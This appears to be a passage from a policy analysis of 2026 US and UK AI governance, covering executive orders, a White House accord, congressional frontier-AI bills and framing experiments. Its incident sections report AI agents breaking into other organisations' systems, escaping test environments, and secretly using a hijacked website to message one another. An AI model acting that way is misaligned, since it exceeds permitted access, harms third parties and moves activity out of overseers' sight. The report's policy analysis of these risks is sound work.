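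Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team on criminal misuse. But the institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI systems, a subject missing from Lutnick's list of priorities. Adopting the word "security" pushed rights out in both countries, but did not require either to stop working on loss of control.

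A year after the American renaming, the Trump administration took up testing before release, which it had previously resisted. Mondaq attributes the shift to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls the order he signed on 2 June a scaled-back version. The proposed review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

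The signed order works as follows, on the account in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026):

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, develops a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
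4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The order also says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expect that a voluntary process could harden into a standard that companies feel they have to meet. By December some observers thought this had happened. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

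Outsiders have had trouble judging how voluntary the process is, because the government did not publish its terms. Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump to release them on 9 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They warned that the framework could let officials deny the public access to a model, and could favour the largest laboratories. As in Sacramento, groups with quite different fears agreed to demand disclosure.

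### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms more critically: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The News International (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

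In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. One of its vice chairs is building a system for such reports. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to a White House account of the first meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House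 AI task force*, adds that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

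| Measure | Who has to act | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the 2023 order | Developers of the most powerful models | Penalties under the Defense Production Act, until Trump revoked the order |
| 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI | Federal agencies | OMB can press them, but their AI officers can grant waivers |
| June 2026 order | Agencies must run the testing process; developers may take part | No penalty for developers, and no licensing power |
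| September accord and December deadlines | Six companies, by their own promise | No legal penalty |

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". The accord fails the first durability test, which only the memo and the June order's instructions to agencies pass.

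Companies may still have strong reasons to comply. The government is an important customer. In May 2026 the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that ignored the task force would also be defying the head of US intelligence. This pressure can work quickly, but it depends on the president's continued interest.

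State law could make part of the accord enforceable. If OpenAI committed in its published safety framework to having an outside auditor examine each new model, skipping an audit could violate SB 53, even though the law itself doesn't require audits. A preemption law that displaced SB 53 would remove this way to enforce a promise made to the White House.

### Did security replace the concern with catastrophe?

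Much of the original concern about deliberate misuse survived in the language of security. Biden's order, the renamed institute's instructions and the task force's planned study all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. An administration that rejected "safety" as a pretext for regulation could still accept that a model might help an enemy attack a power grid. The larger change was in the remedy, which went from compulsory reports to voluntary access.

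Loss of control fared worse, at least until the autumn of 2026. Biden's order named both self-replication and evasion of human control. If a company had found that its new model hid its abilities from testers and tried to copy itself to another server, it would have had to report its test results once the model crossed the threshold. The June 2026 order selects models by their skill at cyberattacks. A model that can copy itself across networks would probably qualify, since that takes some hacking skill, but one that only deceives its overseers might not. In either case, the developer would not have to disclose what it found.

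The accord and the task force brought the subject back. Their interest in "model control" probably came more from the summer's incidents than from the word "security", because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems without any enemy directing them. Still, security officials already had an established way of treating an intrusion as serious, whoever or whatever was behind it.

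But security agencies usually work with a trusted company against an outside attacker, and they keep what they learn secret. If the danger is that a developer can't control its own model, someone needs to check the developer's judgement. The external auditors could do this, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments don't require anyone to make the findings public.

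## Congress in 2026: frontier bills after a summer of AI incidents

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national AI standard that would displace state laws. Later that year, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and Democrats won both chambers. By early December, members of Congress had written three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stricter state laws. None of the frontier bills has become law, but the year is still a useful test of the advocacy coalition framework's claim that a shock can open the way to major policy change if a coalition exploits it.

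### One standard instead of fifty

President Trump had told his science adviser Michael Kratsios and his AI adviser David Sacks to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The White House published a framework on 20 March that called for "a minimally burdensome national standard", "not fifty discordant ones", as Mitchell reported in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (2026). The framework left most of the details to Congress, where lobbyists could still contest them.

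Opponents of regulation had far more money. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a $100 million political fund called Leading the Future, promised a "digital army of activists" to call and email lawmakers. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backed, planned to spend another $100 million. On the other side, a new child-protection group had at least $10 million and had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, said that protecting children was the only way to win that coalition's support for preemption. Catastrophic risk is not part of the bargain Mitchell describes.

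In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would have imposed reporting duties like those in California's and New York's frontier laws, set up a system of independent auditors and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, in return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

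Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that week (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to put the Center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

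So Congress had a bipartisan draft on catastrophic risk before the summer's best-known incident.

### The incidents and the response

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know who. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agent had done it during a test of hacking ability, in which the company had deliberately left safeguards off. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that the agent used two models, one of them an internal prototype, and also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology firm.

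Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models that same day. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. They cited the hack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They had probably prepared most of the bill beforehand, since two days is very little time to write one.

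The same goes for the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's revision of their June draft. They introduced it on the day of OpenAI's admission, and it already listed loss of control among the incidents developers must report. A clearer effect came a month later, when Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for new language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

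In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The Senate was still on its summer break (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Accounts from insiders added to the pressure. In October, OpenAI fired three employees. One said they were fired for their commitment to safety, which the company denied. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that AI companies needed to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

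Some positions had moved since California's fight over SB 1047. In 2024 an industry group derided that bill as science fiction. In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that developers were losing control of rogue agents and called it "science fiction come to life" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, emailed congressional offices on 9 September to ask for "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a kill switch in October.

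Republican leaders moved much less. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a Senate bill might appear within a week. Five days later, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, publicly wondered whether it would get "any traction". Trump had just called the issue a "hoax", and several senators said that their party's policy lunch had hardly touched on it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance.

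### The letter of 16 September

The next day, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they made three demands of any federal framework:

1. The government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must audit advanced models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
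3. Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can go further.

The signers included AI-safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

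The letter combines the catastrophic-risk and product-safety framings. It describes "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", but it argues for regulation on the grounds that technology companies have released products that endanger users and so should not be allowed to set their own safety rules. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can accept that argument. Consumer Reports can apply to AI the principle it would apply to a car seat, and a child-safety group can apply what it learned from social media.

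In the advocacy coalition framework's terms, the signers share policy core beliefs about who should make the rules and about keeping state power. Their deep core beliefs probably differ a good deal, since a conservative family group and Public Citizen are unlikely to agree on how far government should restrain business in general. They may not form a lasting coalition, because signing a letter takes little coordination. They also had to rank their demands. Child safety rules for chatbots and whistleblower protections appear near the end, among measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but fall outside the minimum, although the letter opens by citing whistleblowers.

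The major civil-rights and digital-rights organisations did not sign the letter. Those absent include the American Civil Liberties Union and EPIC, which had fought for stronger rules in Colorado. Some signers, such as Public Knowledge and Common Cause, work on rights, but the letter never mentions discrimination, privacy or due process, so an employer could meet every demand in it and still use a program that shortlists fewer women.

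The absence of rights groups doesn't prove a disagreement, since they may not have been invited or may have been busy that week. A week earlier, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, had signed the letter asking Trump to publish the terms of his testing process. But that letter asked only for disclosure, while this one set out a federal framework centered on catastrophic risk.

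### Five proposals

The bills differ most in who tests a model and what happens if it fails.

| | Shutdown bill | Senate talks | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced 23 July | Terms reported in September, no published text | Introduced in July, revised in November | Announced 3 December | Outline in November, discussion draft in December |
| Sponsors | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | July: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others; November: Trahan | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
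| Regulator | Homeland Security; its cybersecurity agency writes the rules | Commerce Secretary could demand proof of precautions | New office in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through its AI standards centre |
| Testing | None reported | Unsettled | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
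| Power to block a model | Emergency order to shut down or limit it | Block release, subject to court challenge | Suspend development, release or internal use | No release without approval | Block release; emergency halt |
| Liability and penalties | Up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch, $20 million for defying an order | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | July: up to $1 million a day per violation, $10 million for defying an emergency order | None reported | Liability for unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties |
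| State laws | No preemption reported | Overridden | July: no new state rules on the same subjects; November: states can go further | States can go further | States can go further |

The shutdown bill is the narrowest. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and a cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which companies and models the law covers (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California had dropped its shutdown requirement to pass SB 53, but a Texas Republican was now sponsoring one in Congress.

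The Senate talks revived another idea that California had dropped. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms under which developers would owe a duty of care and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Safety advocates would have gained SB 1047's central principle nationally but, in exchange, lost their existing state laws to federal preemption.

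The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to examine in detail. On the account in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version worked as follows for the largest developers:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follows it and has an independent auditor check its compliance every year.
2. It hires a licensed verifier, which continually assesses whether its precautions are adequate and can see unredacted records at any time.
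3. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
4. The secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The developer can demand a hearing and go to court, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew an order.

Precautions count as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the EU rule that residual risk must be acceptable, but it explicitly weighs commercial and social benefits. A model that promised new cancer drugs could therefore be allowed more risk than one that wrote advertisements. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the flexibility and argues that it lets practice improve without Congress rewriting technical standards. But there is no accepted figure for the risk,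 so a verifier could approve almost anything short of an obvious emergency.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have protected developers from the government by making orders under the act, with their hearings and deadlines, the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month. Companies may prefer a strict statute to ad hoc restrictions like these.

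Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. Hashim and colleagues, who openly favour tough rules, call it the strongest of the three December texts. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and require human oversight of AI research. However, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

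The July hack is useful for comparing the proposals because the prototype involved was still unreleased. A licence for release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have tested the prototype earlier, and Hugging Face could have brought a claim against OpenAI for what its agent did. Under the shutdown bill, the government could have stopped the agent only after someone noticed it, and Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent it was.

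Choosing which department oversees AI also means choosing how to frame its risks. Giving the job to Homeland Security frames a rogue model as an attack. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons, to test advanced AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that the department would then have to propose a permanent system of oversight. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge so that safety work would happen in public instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". This fits Jacobson and colleagues' idea of subsystem shopping.

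### Capture, China and the patchwork

Critics of several kinds warn of regulatory capture, in which the largest AI companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Those companies can afford auditors and lawyers, while smaller rivals may not be able to. OpenAI's sudden enthusiasm for legislation makes the charge somewhat more plausible. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has repeatedly warned that those companies' agendas could determine federal policy. In November a group that included both prominent safety researchers and people hostile to their cause accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

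Supporters can answer the objection about small rivals, because the FRONTIER Act's ongoing verification would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The September letter's first demand, that government write the standards, is meant to prevent capture. Their case is weaker on auditors. A developer under the FRONTIER Act would choose and hire its own verifier, as companies hire accountants, and a verifier that referred its client to the government might struggle to find another. To address this, the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. A government evaluator, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not be paid by the developer but may still hope for a job there later.

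House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its edge over China. But none of the five proposals is a moratorium. His objection applies to a separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, and to a lesser degree to the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities. It is a weak objection to a requirement to report accidents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that Congress should stop letting the industry do what it wants and should establish independent testing and strong federal standards.

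Critics can also question how consistently the administration has protected that lead. Records released in November showed that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Still, a rule that delayed every American model by six months could narrow the lead regardless of chip sales, so the length of any testing period matters.

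The most practical objection is about conflicting state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte presented a uniform standard as a way to give developers clear rules and keep America in the lead. Adam Thierer, a critic of Cantwell's position, said there would be no compromise unless she got serious about preemption. Her side answers that a weak federal law would remove working state protections. The July text was at least narrow. It listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets but did not cover state rules on how businesses use AI, so Colorado could have kept its notice requirement for rejected job applicants.

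### Which shock changed what

Sponsors credit the incidents with prompting their bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". But politicians usually cite the latest news, and the timing of the bills supports the sponsors' claim less clearly.

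The incidents seem to explain the new interest in shutdown orders, containment and government testers much better than they explain the retreat from preemption. In September, two months after the Hugging Face hack, the Senate negotiators still meant to override state laws. Trahan dropped preemption from the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, sixteen days after the election. By then Jacobs, her co-sponsor Don Beyer and other Democrats had rejected it, and they no longer had much reason to accept it as part of a deal. The election, a shock from outside the policy subsystem, probably did more to preserve state laws than the incidents did.

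A third influence was new evidence about how fast AI was improving. In the autumn METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's development work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). OpenAI then published similar but less alarming evidence about itself. The revised FRONTIER Act accordingly added the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without people.

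Hashim and colleagues see the absence of preemption from all three December texts as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but it looks more like a shift among Democrats. Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Schiff's bill has no Republican sponsor, and the SAFE AI Act has one, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who likes that it leaves room for her state's own safeguards. That is a conservative argument against preemption, but so far few Republicans have used it to support frontier regulation.

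### The incoming Congress

In September, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass expires in early January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

That is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted to override. The obvious way to win Republican votes is to offer preemption, but many Democrats have just ruled that out.

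Democrats may not vote the same way either. Irwin and colleagues point out that the Democrats who won vary widely and have little consensus. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The question combined electricity bills, lost jobs and loss of control, so the result gives legislators little guidance on frontier models. The party also hasn't settled who would write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

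The new majority will be able to investigate without Trump's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, which could reveal incidents that companies have kept quiet. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants "constant oversight" of frontier models.

States could still act before Congress does. In November a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the proposal with the legislature from January, when no federal law will block it.

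## Experiments on which framings move voters and legislators

Laws in the EU, California and New York now address catastrophic risk from AI, as do several bills before Congress. Voter demand may not explain this, since extinction came last when researchers tested which dangers of AI would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Studies of legislators suggest other ways a framing can reach them.

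### What makes people willing to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. A message scored above zero if respondents chose it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and zero if they chose it equally often as each.

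Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, while messages about weapons did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues regard extinction as a real danger and did not want to belittle it.

They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these mechanisms on AI. Wording may also matter more than the ranking suggests. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy line about extinction could have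 had a similar effect.

A British trial reached the same result by a different method. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, had proposed message experiments in the United States and Britain. In March 2026 the organisation, which studies social movements, reported on a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people ready to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, although signing a petition during a survey is among the easiest political actions.

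Jobs came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the American test had no environmental messages. Extinction did worst in both, and this finding is more convincing than it would be from either study alone because the two differed in country, method and list of harms.

Extinction is only part of the catastrophic-risk framing, though. California's SB 53, for example, covers much smaller disasters, including some that involve weapons of mass destruction. In the American test, messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, and they appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who needs Republican support would probably do better talking about bioweapons than about extinction.

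### Has opinion moved since?

Both tests took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations' computers. For a baseline, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. Of those surveyed, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought people were likely to lose control of it.

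Respondents seem more alarmed in the polls from autumn 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival.

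The questions behind the 53 and 73 percent figures measure different things, since people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the difference is not evidence of a 20-point rise. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found that wording matters a good deal. The polling organisation Pew includes a middle answer, which 37 percent of respondents chose, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited. In all five surveys, more people had a negative view than a positive one.

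Trends from a single pollster are more informative. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Part of the liberal rise may have happened before the message tests. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll conducted 18–21 September, suggests concern was still growing. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

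In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75 percent worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026 that concern had since grown, after a week of public warnings.

Concern has grown, in the United States mostly on the left, but this doesn't show that extinction now mobilises people better than jobs do, because the polls measured worry while the message tests compared reasons for acting. The gap could narrow if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that extinction fails because it resembles nothing in people's experience. A message about an AI agent that hacked a company should then do better, since that has happened. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans were worried about jobs and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people evidently fear the technology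 and still use it. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Advocates can also approach legislators directly. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. They randomly varied whether each email contained a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank, and whether it emphasised technological competition or AI's ethical implications. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, and another was about the rivalry between the US and China.

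*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories increased it by 34 percent, and it treats the two as equally effective. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks and webinar registrations and attendance. Regardless of party, legislators responded as much to ethical framings as to economic ones. Engagement was higher in better-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy.

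An increase of 34 percent can still be small. If five in every hundred offices had responded to the control email, fewer than seven would have responded to a story. Clicking on a link is also very different from voting for a bill, and neither of the two framings concerned catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment is good evidence that legislators were open from the start to concerns other than competitiveness. Advocates could get them to consider discrimination with one well-chosen case. Getting a lasting law depended on much else, as Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act showed.

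Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether how the public talks about AI leads how Congress talks about it. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets on AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify framings of AI in terms of innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. He then used time-series models that account for each group's own trend to estimate how the groups' attention moved together from week to week. The table shows how much Congress's tweets on a theme changed when the public's tweets on that theme rose by one standard deviation, a sizeable but ordinary weekly swing.

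| Theme | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

Congress had only a slight influence on the public. A similar rise in Congress's tweets about AI was associated with only a 2.4 percent increase in the public's. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special role on ethics.

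The conclusion about ethics is a little too strong. The estimate can't be distinguished from zero, but it probably can't be distinguished from the estimate for innovation either. People who tweet with "#AI" are an odd sample of the public, and both they and Congress may have been reacting to the same events. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff did not track catastrophic risk separately.

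The study's trends may be more revealing than its models. Ethics came up in almost none of Congress's AI tweets in 2017 but in about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject mostly from other sources, and academics, journalists and advocacy groups are the obvious candidates. The catastrophe framing could enter politics in the same way, without much public pressure.

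### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many rights advocates believe that the catastrophic-risk framing gained ground at their expense. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the "distraction argument" that devoting limited talent, funding and attention to unlikely disasters takes them from people whom AI is already harming, often members of marginalised groups. On this view, equality has to wait until the speculative risks have been dealt with.

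The argument that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms combines a claim about what people worry about with a claim about scarce resources. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about worry in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic dangers from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

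With so many participants, a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. They also couldn't test whether one story crowds out another before it reaches readers, because the researchers chose what everyone read. Newspaper editors have limited front-page space, so running one story can mean leaving out another. In Schiff's data, weeks with more *New York Times* coverage of AI also had about 13 percent more tweets about it from Congress, so what editors leave out could matter even if readers can worry about two things at once.

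*AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) reports that civic initiatives on AI safety receive less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding, and that the organisations are divided between immediate harms and extinction. Even if every donor to the extinction camp switched to the immediate-harms camp, that camp would still have a tiny fraction of what industry spends. But losing one grant to a rival cause could be decisive for a group with three employees, so competition over funding is plausible even if it explains little of industry's advantage.

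*Mind the Gap!* examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed 2,874 purely as safety, 2,959 purely as ethics and only 609 as mixed. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The near-equal totals are evidence against the idea that safety has deprived ethics of researchers, though they can't show how much ethics would have grown without competition from safety.

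Public surveys can't settle whether one framing of AI risk takes legislative time from another, and the legislative record is mixed. The clearest displacement happened in the March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which made it optional to assess risks to rights but kept the assessment of loss of control compulsory. But California's bill against AI discrimination gained nothing from the defeat of SB 1047, and Colorado's 2024 law fell even though it had no rival law on catastrophic risk.

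Warnings about catastrophe can even help people who have other concerns about AI. In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), Mittelstadt and Wachter, who work on data ethics and technology regulation at Oxford, argue that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth.

### How the least mobilising framing became law

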